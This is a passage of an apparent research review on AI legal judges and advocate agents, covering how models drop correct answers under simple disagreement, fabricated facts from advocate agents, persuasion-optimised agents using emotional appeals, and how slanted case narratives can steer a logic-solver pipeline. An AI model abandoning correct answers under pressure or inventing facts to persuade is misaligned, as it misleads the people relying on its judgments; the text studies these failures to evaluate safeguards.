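### Disagreement after the first answer

Pressure can also come after the model has answered. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* tested this with 180 questions, mostly on US law, including bar exam questions, contract clauses and invented scenarios. When a model answered correctly, the researchers challenged it without giving any legal support. Models abandoned their correct answer in 62.1% of 6,305 interactions. On questions with four options, they switched to the wrong answer the researchers suggested 49.6% of the time. Random switching among the three wrong options would produce that answer at most a third of the time, so the suggestion also affected which wrong answer the models chose.

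Simple disagreement, without any claim to be a lawyer, was enough to change models' answers. Even the model that best resisted claimed legal authority changed its answer on 70.7% of questions under simple disagreement. Another model ranked second-safest on a score that gave extra weight to authority, yet it kept its correct answers through a sequence of challenges on fewer than 7% of the questions. Accuracy did not predict resistance. The models' first answers were right between 60.0% and 68.9% of the time, while their scores for yielding varied more than fourfold.

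In studies outside law, pressure worked without an appeal to authority, but the most effective kind varied. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, a bare statement of the wrong answer succeeded 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority. In *Jagged Judges*, the most effective opening challenge was a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. A test that uses only one kind of pressure can therefore rank models in the wrong order.

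The amount of pressure matters too. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while a false counterclaim changed 15% to 34%. *Jagged Judges* challenged nine judge models for ten turns. Scripted challenges changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the model. When another language model wrote each challenge in response to the conversation so far, the range was 62% to 91%.

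These rates are far above the 2% to 9% that the same models showed under repetition and trivial changes, so random variation cannot account for them. A low rate of random change did not protect a model from pressure either. Claude 4.6 Opus had the lowest rate, at 2%, but changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so clearer cases would presumably produce lower rates.

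When a verdict changed, it usually moved away from the correct answer. This is partly because the challenger always argued for the opposite of the model's first verdict, and a model that starts out mostly right has more correct verdicts than wrong ones to change. A legal advocate, by contrast, argues for the same side whether or not the judge currently agrees.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) may explain some of the differences between studies. Models tended to hold their answer when they could easily check the user's claim, and gave way when checking was difficult and they had no verified answer of their own. On hard puzzles, maximum reasoning eliminated these concessions in both models tested. Legal questions range from easy to check, such as whether the watch cost more than 10,000 euros, to hard to check, such as whether a restriction on speech went further than necessary. The difficulty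 of checking may be why extra reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 in *AFL-Law*, where the cases had reached a supreme court.

### Which failures a second advocate could address

A second advocate is unlikely to fix random variation. The models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested were given arguments for both sides and still answered the same question differently on different runs. Advocate agents could even increase the variation, because they are also language models and may write different arguments each time. Running the system repeatedly and comparing the results addresses the problem more directly.

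Opposing advocates may reduce a judge model's sensitivity to wording in some cases but not others. If two paraphrases of the watch case lead the advocates to the same facts and elements, the judge receives much the same material either way. But if "let him have it" replaces "handed him the watch", the wording may mislead the advocates before it misleads the judge. The advocates also can't change the form of the question, which caused much of the trouble in the studies by Purushothama and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. That form can be set in advance without advocates or added expense.

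An opposing advocate can help most when a judge model is under pressure. It can dismiss irrelevant opinions, contest a client's version of events and, with access to the official text, expose a false citation. It can also break an apparent consensus. When the judge model is told only "you are wrong", a second advocate gives it a reason to keep its answer.

Every advocate also puts pressure on the judge. The persuader in *Jagged Judges* was a language model told to change a judge's mind, which is close to an advocate agent's job, and it succeeded more often than any script. The pressure tests here, like Suttle and Lillis's persuasion trials, applied pressure from only one side, so they don't show what happens when two advocates push in opposite directions.

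An advocate's best chance is probably to make claims easier to check. In the watch case, an advocate arguing against the fraud charge can quote the sentence about Keller keeping her eyes on Roth and name the element of fraud it defeats, so that the judge model can verify the point in the text. Simply insisting that the crime was theft would only add more disagreement.

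## How agents build opposing arguments from facts and statutes

L4M and LexGuard, two systems by the same four researchers, have advocate agents set out their arguments in a form that a program or a person can check. Each advocate returns a fact–statute argument, which pairs facts from the case with the statutes those facts are supposed to satisfy or rule out. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, November 2025) presented L4M, and LexGuard followed in May 2026.

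### One narrative, two readers

In L4M, a prosecutor agent and a defence agent receive the same case narrative. The prosecutor's instruction is to "maximise conviction" and the defence agent's is to "maximise acquittal". Neither sees the other's work, because a single model handling both roles might blend them. Each agent returns two lists:

- Facts, broken into short parts such as who did what to what. Each has a weight between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence supports it. In the watch case, one entry might be "Roth, took, watch, 0.95".
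- Statutes that may apply, ranked by probability. The ranking starts from a search that matches the case to a database of statutes by meaning rather than by exact words.

A neutral third model translates both agents' lists into logic and tags each statement with the agent it came from. A solver then looks for contradictions, and the agents can revise the entries that cause them.

LexGuard also has two separate readers, but they return more information about each fact. As Chen and colleagues describe it, every fact has a link to the passage that supports it and a type matching a kind of legal element, such as conduct, mental state, amount, causation or exception. The prosecutor agent concentrates on facts that support liability, while the defence agent looks for missing elements, exceptions and other ways to read the events.

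The links make invented facts easier to catch. If an agent makes up a witness who heard Roth boast about the watch, it has no passage to link to. The links are less useful against manipulative framing, because a planted sentence is in the narrative. An agent that lists "every lawyer calls it a textbook fraud" as a fact can link to those exact words.

Models often name too many statutes, a fault that LexGuard's debates within groups of similar statutes also address. When Chen and colleagues tested L4M against other models, DeepSeek V3 found about 45% of the applicable general provisions, which are rules that cut across offences, such as the rule on repeat offenders. Only about 10% of the general provisions it named were correct. Requiring a model to explain why fraud fits better than theft may make it less likely to list both.

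### Two arguments about the watch

For the original watch case, where the right answer is theft, the two agents might return something like this:

| | Prosecutor agent | Defence agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Lied about a present for his father, then ran off with the watch | Asked to see the watch in daylight |
| Mental state | Meant to keep it, since he ran and still had it a week later | Nothing helpful in the text |
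| Amount | 8,000 euros | 8,000 euros, below the 10,000-euro threshold |
| Causation | Keller handed him the watch because she believed the lie | Keller kept her eyes on him, so the lie never led her to give up control |
| Exception | None | None, since nothing suggests he thought the watch was his |
| Statutes | Fraud, theft | Neither, or at most theft under the lower clause |

The choice between theft and fraud depends on the causation row. Both entries in that row can link to genuine passages, because Keller did hand Roth the watch and did keep watching him. A link therefore shows only that the passage exists, and someone still has to judge whether Keller gave up control of the watch by handing it across the counter. Debating theft and fraud together should at least draw attention to this row, since most of the others fit either offence.

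The defence agent's best arguments against the two charges conflict. Its best argument against fraud is that Keller never gave up control of the watch, but its best argument against theft is that she gave it up willingly when she handed it over. A human lawyer can argue in the alternative that each charge fails on a different reading. A system that pools facts into a single list would have to record that Keller both did and did not give up control.

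Neither agent has much reason to argue for the correct verdict, either. In this example, fraud carries up to five years and theft of an 8,000-euro watch only three, so a prosecutor agent seeking the heaviest sentence would argue for fraud. A defence agent that follows L4M's instruction literally would argue for acquittal and have no reason to concede theft. The correct verdict, theft, could still emerge if the prosecutor accepted it as a fallback and the defence attacked fraud first, but each would be making a concession that its instructions do not mention.

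### What LexGuard's prompts ask for

LexGuard's appendix prints the prompts for each agent, and they are milder than L4M's stated instructions. They also differ from the main text's account of the system. Each agent has one prompt for choosing statutes and another for extracting facts:

| | Choosing statutes | Extracting facts |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | "accuse in this case" | "accuse in this case" |
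| Defence | "support the prosecution's position in this case" | "defend the case" |

As printed, the defence agent's instruction is to choose statutes for the prosecution. This may be a misprint, because the line above it gives the prompt's purpose as selecting provisions for the defence. If the researchers ran the instruction as printed, both agents chose statutes for the prosecution, and only the fact extraction was adversarial. In the paper's worked example, about a drug sale, the defence agent left out the repeat-offender provision that the prosecutor had listed. A defender would be expected to do this, but one example isn't enough to establish which instruction the researchers used.

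None of the four prompts includes instructions to link to passages or produce typed facts. The two fact prompts specify plain prose or bullet points, and the facts in the worked example have no quotations. The links may come from code that the appendix leaves out. The appendix also has no prompt for the debate over similar statutes, so it is unclear which agent would argue for theft and which for fraud, or whether they take sides in that way.

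Both fact prompts request as much information as possible and state the agent's role in a single sentence at the end. This probably helps honesty, since a prosecutor agent that lists everything will also list facts that help the defence, but it also makes the two agents more alike. L4M's instructions should produce more contrast, but they also give each agent more reason to omit inconvenient facts.

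A further prompt combines the two accounts and sorts the facts into fixed fields. It calls the agents "Analyst 1" and "Analyst 2", so it does not show which side each account came from. The model that combines the accounts therefore cannot discount them for partisanship, whereas Diamond and Zeisel thought the student judges did. L4M's tags would allow such discounting, although the researchers use them to trace errors rather than to weigh the two sides.

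The defence agent's most useful findings may not fit the fields. For general provisions, the prompt calls for only the fields that are true. For specific offences, it gives set values for subject, action, object and intent. The fact that Keller never agreed to Roth's leaving has no obvious place among these, because it concerns something the owner did not do. Unless one of the set values captures it, the combining step could drop the fact that separates theft from fraud, even though an advocate had found it.

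### What a second reader adds

A simpler design has one neutral agent read the file. In *VERDICT* (2026), a clerk agent extracts the key facts, and an assistant agent uses them to search for statutes and then removes irrelevant results. If the clerk overlooks that Keller watched Roth, the search starts from an account in which she only handed him the watch. No other agent at that stage is assigned to look for facts the clerk missed.

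With two readers, the system can keep every fact that either of them found. How much this helps depends on whether they tend to miss the same facts. Suppose each agent misses a relevant fact with probability $p$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one agent's miss gives no information about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same facts. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

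If each agent misses 20% of facts and their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. If the correlation is 0.8, both miss

$$0.04 + 0.8 \times 0.16 = 0.168$$

or 16.8%. Out of every 100 relevant facts, the first reader misses 20. An independent second reader would recover 16 of those on average, but a highly correlated one would recover only about three.

Pooling also lets in more false facts. Suppose that each agent has a 10% chance of reporting some particular false fact, such as that Keller told Roth he could leave. The system could accept a fact that either agent reports, or it could insist that both report it:

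| | One reader | Either reports it, errors independent | Either reports it, correlation 0.8 | Both report it, errors independent | Both report it, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fact missed | 20% | 4% | 16.8% | 36% | 23.2% |
| False fact accepted | 10% | 19% | 11.8% | 1% | 8.2% |

When the two readers are highly correlated, the second makes less difference under either rule, and most of the first reader's omissions and inventions remain. Requiring agreement has a particular drawback for advocates, because each side is likely to leave out facts that help only the other.

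These rates are invented, and neither the L4M paper nor the LexGuard paper reports a correlation between the agents' errors. There is reason to expect a high one, because LexGuard's agents use GPT-5.2 by default and read the same text. In the drug-sale example, both agents reported that the defendant had turned himself in, although he was arrested in the printed case text. Surrender can reduce a sentence under Chinese law, so a prosecutor would have no partisan reason to invent it. Manipulative framing in the shared narrative probably raises the correlation further.

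Opposite instructions could help even if the two agents' errors are correlated, because their pooled list can't miss more facts than the better agent misses alone. If the instruction to defend makes the defence agent more careful, so that it misses 8% of the facts that help the defence instead of 20%, the pooled list will miss at most 8% of them. The student lawyers in the experiment by Lind and colleagues behaved somewhat like this, since partisans with a weak case looked for more facts than neutral investigators did.

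Researchers would have to compare two opposed readers with two neutral ones to find out whether language models do the same. Chen and colleagues found that LexGuard identified fewer of the applicable statutes without its defence agent, but removing that agent removes both the second reading and the opposition. If two neutral readers did as well as two advocates, a system could benefit from a second reading without the partisanship.

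### Training advocates by self-play

Better advocates might find more relevant material and argue more clearly. *ASP2LJ* (2025) describes a system that trains lawyer agents through self-play, in which they argue against each other. This training needs many varied disputes, but real Chinese cases are very unevenly distributed across dispute types. The paper's figures for 2021 include 809,843 inheritance disputes and one dispute over a cargo handling contract.

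They therefore had GPT-4o invent cases. For each one, it received a few randomly chosen legal provisions and wrote the facts, the plaintiff's claim and the defendant's reply, but no verdict. A plaintiff's lawyer and a defendant's lawyer then argued over three rounds. GPT-4o scored each argument out of 15, with up to five points for each of these:

- citing relevant laws and precedents
- presenting its own view and rebutting the other side
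- giving a full account of the case.

The lawyer agents revised their arguments in response to feedback. The researchers then used the highest- and lowest-scoring versions for preference training, which makes a model more likely to write like the better example and less likely to write like the worse one. The trained agents argued real cases, and a judge model used their arguments along with retrieved laws and precedents.

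This scoring rewards good arguments rather than victories, so a lawyer gains nothing directly by misleading the judge to win a case. The points for a full account of the case should also discourage lawyers from leaving out inconvenient facts. But part of the score depends on persuasiveness, and the invented cases have no correct verdict, so the score cannot show whether a persuasive argument would mislead the judge.

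Training the lawyer agents brought modest benefits. In the 30 criminal cases among 120 rare cases, the judge named the right charge 85.0% of the time with trained lawyers and 82.3% with untrained ones, a difference of less than one case. Training also raised the score for choosing legal provisions from 0.114 to 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the retrieval of laws and precedents hurt performance on every measure more than removing the training did.

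More training did not help consistently either. In a separate test on 120 cases, accuracy on the charge rose from 83% before training to 90% after one round and 95% after two. Accuracy on prison terms rose from 6% to 10% and then fell back to 6%. The lawyer model was Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which is small and old, and a stronger model might have less to gain. In another small test, arguments from GPT-4o helped the judge choose provisions slightly better than arguments from an untrained Qwen, so using a better model as the advocate may bring some of the same benefit as training.

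None of these tests used manipulated cases. A lawyer that cites more law and gives fuller accounts might be better at exposing a slanted narrative, but it might also repeat the slant more fluently.

### Advocates that can decline to argue

An advocate that has no argument to make may invent one, which can cause more trouble than a weak argument. In *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, Zhang and Ashley (2025) tested whether agents could recognise when they had no argument and stop. They use "manipulation" to mean an advocate misleading its audience with false facts or baseless arguments, not someone slanting the case before the advocate reads it.

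Their cases concern trade secrets in US law. Each consists of four to six standard factors, taken from a list of 26, and each factor favours one side. For example, security measures favour the plaintiff, while disclosing the information in negotiations favours the defendant. The plaintiff's agent compares the current case with a precedent that the plaintiff won. The defendant's agent distinguishes that precedent and offers one that the defendant won, and the plaintiff replies. The researchers generated 90 sets of cases for each of three scenarios:

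- **Arguable:** the current case shares relevant factors with both precedents, so each side has something to argue.
- **Mismatched:** the precedents came out the wrong way, so the plaintiff's precedent is one that the plaintiff lost. The agents should decline to argue.
- **Non-arguable:** the current case has no factors in common with either precedent. Again, the agents should decline.

In the reflective system, one agent drafts an argument and a second, called the factor analyst, compares it with the listed factors. The analyst can point out invented factors or end the process if the argument has no basis. A third agent improves the wording without adding facts. The first agent can revise the draft once, and the other two then check it again.

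Zhang and Ashley compared this with three simpler arrangements: a single agent, a single agent with a more careful prompt, and two agents who argued against each other without any checking. The last is the closest to plain advocacy, and it almost never declined when it should have:

| Model | Mismatched, plain debate | Mismatched, reflective | Non-arguable, plain debate | Non-arguable, reflective |
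|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 73.3% | 0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 92.2% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 1.1% | 87.8% | 6.7% | 87.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.1% | 92.2% | 0% | 42.2% |

The careful prompt, which included an instruction to decline when an argument had no basis, helped little on its own. No model declined in more than 9% of mismatched cases or 18% of non-arguable ones. In these tests, having an opponent did not stop advocates from making baseless arguments, but a separate checker that could end the process often did.

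The low figures for non-arguable cases are surprising, since having no common factors should be the clearest reason to stop. This is possibly because a mismatched outcome is visible in a label, while finding that no factors are shared requires comparing several lists. In one example, GPT-4o-mini with the careful prompt claimed that the current case and a precedent both involved disclosure in a public forum, although the current case did not.

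Compared with plain debate, checking also reduced invention for three of the four models. In the non-arguable cases, the number of factors that GPT-4o invented or attributed to the wrong case fell from about 13% to about 5% of the number supplied. For Llama-4-Maverick, the figure rose slightly, from 2.3% to 3.5%. In the arguable cases, the reflective system used a slightly larger share of the available factors than plain debate, so the checker does not seem to have often made the agents refuse good arguments.

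The test favours the checker in two ways. The analyst's prompt names both conditions that define when it should stop, so the test measures how well a model follows a specific rule. The factors also come as labelled lists, so a short program could apply that rule without error. In the watch case, the hard part is deciding from a story whether Keller gave up control, and Zhang and Ashley left out this kind of interpretation.

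### Checking claims before release

*LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026), a system that answers questions about the Bangladesh Labour Act, relies more on its structure to restrain the advocates. One agent argues for the worker, another looks for exceptions and preconditions that favour the employer, and a third states the governing rule without choosing a winner. The worker's advocate is instructed to make no claim if the evidence supports none. The advocates have no search tool of their own and can cite only passages of the Act that an earlier search has placed in a shared record.

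On 500 questions, unsupported claims fell from 6.4% when the advocates could search for themselves to 1.2% when they could not. Faria and colleagues believe the advocates with search tools mostly cited material outside the shared record, which the checker could not verify, rather than inventing claims. Part of the improvement may therefore come from limiting the advocates to sources the checker can access.

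LabourCrew then gives each claim a trust score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{trust} = 0.35V + 0.25F + 0.20P + 0.20C$$

$V$ is the share of cited passages that exist in the record, $F$ is the share of quotations that match the Act word for word, $P$ depends on how the search found the passages, and $C$ is the advocate's own confidence. The system releases only claims that score above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers had a legal reviewer label a sample of claims as faithful or unfaithful to the evidence, then chose a value meant to keep the expected rate of wrongly accepted claims at or below 10%. The measured rate was 8.1%, compared with 14.7% when a language model decided directly which claims to trust.

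Faria and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Suppose an advocate in the watch case quotes the fraud statute perfectly, finds it through the most trusted kind of search and reports 90% confidence that Roth committed fraud. The claim scores $0.35 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.98$, even though it misapplies the statute. The formula also gives a higher score to an advocate who reports more confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified.

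The 10% limit depends on future claims resembling the ones the reviewer labelled. Someone trying to manipulate the system would look for claims that differ from those, and the researchers did no adversarial testing. The limit therefore helps against ordinary errors but gives no assurance against an attack.

Removing either advocate had little effect on the share of citations in LabourCrew's accepted claims that passed its checks. That share fell from 99.1% to 97.8% without the employer's advocate and to 96.4% without the worker's, compared with 84.2% without the agent that audits the claims. But these figures only cover citations, and an opposing advocate should be most useful for challenging what the other side infers from a passage. Measuring whether the final answers were legally correct would test this more fairly.

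### Whether advocates add their own slant

Any advocate might itself use manipulative framing. *Strategic Persuasion with Trait-Conditioned Multi-Agent Systems for Iterative Legal Argumentation* (Siedler, 2026) offers some evidence on what happens when winning is the only goal. Siedler ran more than 7,000 simulated trials on ten invented cases, giving the prosecution and defence agents traits such as "methodical", "provocative" or "transparent". A judge model read summaries of each team's arguments and gave a verdict.

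Two of the most successful traits were "quantitative", which relies on data and logic, and "charismatic", which is defined as appealing to emotions and rapport "to sway judgment beyond mere facts". In the prosecution's best setup, charismatic prosecutors won 63.8% of their trials. Siedler's advocates also framed cases in slanted ways that he had not programmed. Moralistic agents recast technical evidence in ethical terms, and tenacious ones kept attacking their opponents' credibility.

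Siedler then trained a small model to choose the defence team's traits. Its reward was positive for a verdict of not guilty, negative for guilty, and larger when the judge was more confident. The defence won 41.1% of trials with the traits this model chose, compared with 37.5% with the best fixed combination. That gap may be unreliable because the best fixed result came from trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the training used DeepSeek-R1. The traits the model invented included "evidence-weaver", "measured-skeptic" and "calm-analyst", which sound more like careful argument than emotional appeal. But the cases had no correct verdicts, so we can't tell whether the extra acquittals were deserved.

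L4M's advocates have similar goals, but they are only instructed to pursue them, not trained to win. The format of their answers limits how they can do so. An entry such as "Roth, took, watch, 0.95" or a field for the amount leaves little room for emotional details such as Keller's tears. Omission is harder to prevent. If the prosecutor agent leaves out that Keller kept her eyes on Roth, its list will look complete, and only the defence agent's list can reveal the gap. Word choice can also slant a short entry, since "Keller gave Roth the watch" and "Keller let Roth hold the watch" point to different offences.

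Researchers could measure this slant directly by giving the same advocates a plain and a slanted version of one case and counting how many entries changed in each list. A lawyer could also compare the lists from the plain version with those of a neutral reader, to see what partisanship alone had added or removed. The published tests of L4M and LexGuard score the final decisions instead, so they cannot show whether a wrong answer came from the narrative, an advocate or a later step.

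## How a logic solver checks the arguments against the statutes

LexGuard passes the facts and the proposed statutes to a logic solver, Z3, rather than asking a judge model to choose between the prosecutor's list of facts and the defence's. Z3 is an SMT solver, a type that handles numerical conditions as well as yes-or-no ones. Language models first translate each statute into a formula and each case into a set of values that the formulas can use. Most of the possible errors occur in these translations.

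### From a statute to a formula

In LexGuard, as Chen and colleagues describe it, every rule has the same basic shape:

$$\text{ArticleGuard} \wedge \text{ClauseGuard} \Rightarrow \text{Penalty}$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". A guard is a condition that must be true before the rule applies. The article guard covers the general scope of a statute:

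$$\text{ArticleGuard} = \text{Subject} \wedge \text{Object} \wedge \text{Conduct}$$

Its parts concern who can commit the offence, what interest the statute protects and what kind of act it regulates. The clause guard is more detailed:

$$\text{ClauseGuard} = \text{Elements} \wedge \text{Thresholds} \wedge \text{NoException}$$

The elements are the mental state, the harmful result and the causal link between act and result. Thresholds are numerical conditions, such as an amount of money. The last part is true only if none of the statute's exceptions applies. The penalty is a range for the sentence $y$, in months.

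The two invented statutes from the watch case need one number, the value $v$ of the watch in euros, and six yes-or-no fields:

- *take*: Roth took the watch out of Keller's control
- *agree*: Keller agreed to give up control
- *lie*: Roth told Keller a lie
- *yield*: Keller gave up control because of the lie
- *keep*: Roth meant to keep the watch
- *honest*: Roth honestly believed the watch was his.

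Leaving out the conditions that Roth is a person and the watch is property, and writing $\neg$ for "not", the rules are:

$$\text{Theft, lower clause: } take \wedge \neg agree \wedge keep \wedge v < 10{,}000 \wedge \neg honest \Rightarrow 0 \le y \le 36$$

$$\text{Theft, upper clause: } take \wedge \neg agree \wedge keep \wedge v \ge 10{,}000 \wedge \neg honest \Rightarrow 24 \le y \le 84$$

$$\text{Fraud: } lie \wedge yield \wedge keep \wedge \neg honest \Rightarrow 0 \le y \le 60$$

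In the original case, *take*, *lie* and *keep* are true, *agree*, *yield* and *honest* are false, and $v$ is 8,000. The lower theft clause holds. The upper clause fails because the value is too low, and fraud fails because *yield* is false, so the solver drops both and returns a range of 0 to 36 months. If the watch is worth 12,000 euros, the upper clause holds instead and the range becomes 24 to 84 months.

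Aggravating circumstances then raise the minimum of the range, and mitigating ones lower the maximum. Chen and colleagues don't give the amounts. If a criminal record added six months to the minimum and a confession took twelve months off the maximum, Roth's range would shrink from 0–36 months to 6–24.

LexGuard's formula is too simple for Chinese law. According to China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), an English text of the code, a "lighter" punishment stays within the statutory range, but a "mitigated" one goes below it. LexGuard's formula never lowers the minimum for a mitigating circumstance, so it cannot produce a sentence below the range. Its adjustments can also push the minimum above the maximum. If a thief's long record raises the minimum to 24 months and his full confession lowers the maximum to 18, no sentence fits. The solver then rejects that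 application of the statute, so the system might not classify him as a thief.

### Matching facts and choosing among statutes

LexGuard first looks up the formulas for only the statutes that at least one advocate proposed. It then matches each extracted fact to a field in those formulas, and the solver tests the guards. In L4M, the earlier system, the solver first discards every article whose guard fails, then tests the clauses of the remaining articles.

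Several rules may remain. LexGuard's main priority rule is that a specific clause takes priority over a general one. Formally, clause A takes priority over clause B if A's guard implies B's guard but not the reverse. Suppose another statute punished theft from a museum. It would take priority over the ordinary theft statute, because anyone who met its conditions would also meet those for ordinary theft, while most thieves would not meet the museum statute's. This priority rule does not settle whether theft or fraud takes priority, since neither guard implies the other. Chen and colleagues also list statutory hierarchy, the handling of exceptions and the order of penalties as priority rules, but they give no formulas for these.

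To find which clause of a statute applies, the solver tests the clauses from most to least severe and stops at the first one that passes. A clause passes if it *can* hold given the facts, even if it doesn't have to. This is harmless when every fact is known, but a missing fact can make the solver pick too severe a clause. If nobody recorded the price of the watch, the solver can set $v$ to 12,000. The upper theft clause then passes, and Roth faces two to seven years only because the price is missing.

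A stricter test adds the opposite of the guard to the facts and has the solver check whether the result is contradictory. If it is, the guard must be true given the facts. With the price unknown, neither theft clause would pass this test, and the system would have to obtain the price or name no clause. Chen and colleagues' appendix uses the stricter test to define the solver's aim, but their main text and printed procedure describe the weaker one. The two tests agree whenever every field has a definite value, so whether they give different results depends on how LexGuard fills in fields that the case does not settle.

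### When the conditions conflict

Sometimes the conditions cannot all hold. If the prosecutor agent reports that Keller gave up control because of the lie and the defence agent reports that she did not, the solver receives both *yield* and $\neg yield$. It then returns an unsat (unsatisfiable) core, a set of conditions that contradict one another. L4M has the solver return a minimal core, in which removing any condition would end the contradiction. In a file with two hundred facts and forty rules, the minimal core can be as small as two conditions.

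A core can also combine a fact with a rule. If the prosecutor agent proposes the upper theft clause for the 8,000-euro watch, the core contains the fact $v = 8{,}000$ and the clause's requirement $v \ge 10{,}000$. The value is correct, so the agent has proposed the wrong clause.

The core shows which conditions conflict but not which of them to drop. When LexGuard finds a conflict, it rechecks the facts against the case text or repairs a constraint. In L4M, the model that translates the advocates' lists into logic classifies the cause as a misread fact, a wrongly included statute or an incompatible pair of clauses. It then revises the conditions and reruns the solver, repeating both steps until the result is consistent or no candidate statutes are left.

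So a language model makes the key decision about how to resolve the conflict, and it may do so after rereading the slanted narrative that caused the error. When fraud fails because *yield* is false, the right response is to drop fraud. But the model could instead reread the story and change *yield* to true, and the solver would accept that equally well. Giving the advocates opposite instructions helps here because it makes disagreements more likely, and only a disagreement produces a core. If both advocates make the same mistake, the solver detects no conflict.

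### What the solver guarantees

Chen and colleagues include a category in the structured case record for legally irrelevant attributes, and they require that none of these appears in any guard or penalty formula. It follows that if two records $x$ and $x'$ differ only in irrelevant attributes, the same clauses hold for both:

$$x \equiv_{\neg E} x' \;\Rightarrow\; C^*(x) = C^*(x')$$

Here $E$ is the set of irrelevant attributes, $\equiv_{\neg E}$ means "identical apart from $E$", and $C^*(x)$ is the set of clauses that hold for $x$. The result follows because a formula's value cannot depend on a variable that is not in it. The theft and fraud rules have no fields for whether Roth is a surgeon, whether Keller cries or what every lawyer thinks, so text about these things cannot change what the solver returns for fixed facts. A prompt that tells a model to ignore irrelevant details cannot guarantee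 this.

But $x$ is the structured record, not the narrative. Let $g$ be the step that turns a narrative $n$ into a record, and let $h$ be the solver, so that the system's answer is $h(g(n))$. The guarantee covers only $h$. If a slanted narrative $n'$ produces the same record as $n$, the answer is the same, but nothing ensures that the records match.

The guarantee also requires the advocates to propose the same statutes for both versions, since the solver checks only what they propose. It covers the penalty range but not the sentence. A judge model writes the final decision, and its prompt includes the case description "for reference only", with an instruction not to analyse it again. A paragraph about Mrs Keller's tears could therefore still move Roth's sentence from one year to two, and the solver would accept either sentence.

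### How framing can change the record

Suppose that a rewording leaves each of the six yes-or-no fields in the watch case unchanged 95% of the time, and that the misreadings are independent. The chance that all six stay the same is

$$0.95^6 \approx 0.735$$

or about 74%. The 95% is an invented figure, but it shows how quickly small errors add up. At 99% per field the result is about 94%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 70%, if no two misreadings ever coincide, to 95%, if they always do. The final answer would be somewhat steadier than the record, because some misreadings make no difference. If the model overlooks the lie about the father, the answer is still theft.

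Manipulative framing, however, is targeted, and it only has to change the field that decides the outcome. Someone who wants a conviction for fraud might write that Keller, "completely taken in by the story about the father, let him have it". If the model records both *yield* and *agree* as true, the solver rejects theft and returns fraud. Every logical step is correct, and the output may even look more trustworthy than a chatbot's opinion because it comes with a list of checked conditions.

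If the model changes only *yield* and leaves *agree* false, then in the record Keller gave up control because of the lie but never agreed to do so. These facts satisfy both offences. A lawyer would notice the problem, but the solver would detect it only if somebody had added a rule that *yield* requires *agree*.

LexGuard's printed prompts also include a step that bypasses the advocates. After the solver accepts a statute, another model call fills in the detailed fields that determine which clause applies, such as the quantity of drugs. Its prompt contains the case description and the permitted values, but not the facts that the two advocates extracted. A slanted description could therefore affect the choice of clause even if the defence agent had detected the slant.

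Chen and colleagues traced most of L4M's remaining errors on altered cases to fact extraction, as we would expect from this analysis.

### A drug sale from input to sentence

The appendix to the LexGuard paper follows one Chinese case through the whole system. On 30 August 2019 a man received a message from a buyer, took a payment of 1,000 yuan and delivered two grams of methamphetamine. The case text, the advocates' facts and the solver's results compare as follows:

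| Printed case text | Advocates' facts | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|
| Sold 2 grams of methamphetamine | The same, from both | Drug trafficking, up to three years |
| Administrative detentions and compulsory detoxification between 2015 and 2019 | Earlier convictions within five years, from both | Recidivist, heavier punishment |
| Arrested on 7 November 2019, confessed | Surrendered to the police, from both | Punishment may be mitigated |
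| Born in February 1974 | Not mentioned by either | Age "not provided", assumed to be 18 or over |

The solver handles the first row well. The most severe clause of Article 347, the trafficking statute, starts at 50 grams for heroin and methamphetamine and carries 15 years, life imprisonment or death. The next clause covers 10 to 50 grams and carries at least seven years. Below 10 grams, the sentence is three to seven years if the circumstances are serious and at most three years otherwise. The solver tests the four clauses in that order, and only the last one applies.

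The errors in the second and third rows occur before the solver runs. Under Article 65 of the code, a recidivist is someone who has already been sentenced to imprisonment or a heavier punishment. Administrative detention, which the police can impose without a criminal conviction, does not count. Under Article 67, a suspect who surrenders voluntarily can receive a sentence below the statutory range, while one who merely confesses normally qualifies only for a lighter sentence within it.

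One of these errors hurts the defendant and the other helps him, but they do not cancel out. The code allows probation for many sentences of up to three years, but recidivists can get neither probation nor parole.

The solver applied its rules correctly to the record it received. But some fields in that record, such as "recidivist_status" and "voluntary_surrender_with_confession", are close to legal conclusions, so once a model has marked them as true, there is little left to check. The record also contains entries that the defendant gave the police a significant clue and that he committed several crimes before sentencing, neither of which appears in the printed text. These entries did no harm only because neither advocate proposed the statutes that use them.

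Opposition did not help either. The defence agent's list omitted the recidivism statute, but this had no effect because the system checks every proposal from either side. The agent would have had to dispute the earlier convictions to keep the statute out, but it reported them and added that the defendant had continued to commit crimes after imprisonment.

The confiscation order contains a different mistake. The system selected Article 64 because the defendant had obtained 1,000 yuan in illegal proceeds. But the later, more detailed record describes the property as contraband, and the final judgment confiscates the drugs, which the buyer already had, and does not mention the money.

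The convictions and the surrender may have an innocent explanation. Chen and colleagues call the printed text the full judgment and the input to the model, but it reads like a summary and contains neither the court's findings nor its sentence. Their L4M paper describes what seems to be the same sale, with the same defendant, buyer and price, and says that he surrendered on 7 November. A fuller document may also record a prison sentence. If so, the agents were right and the printed example is incomplete. If not, two advocates with opposite instructions made the same two mistakes, and the solver could not have detected them.

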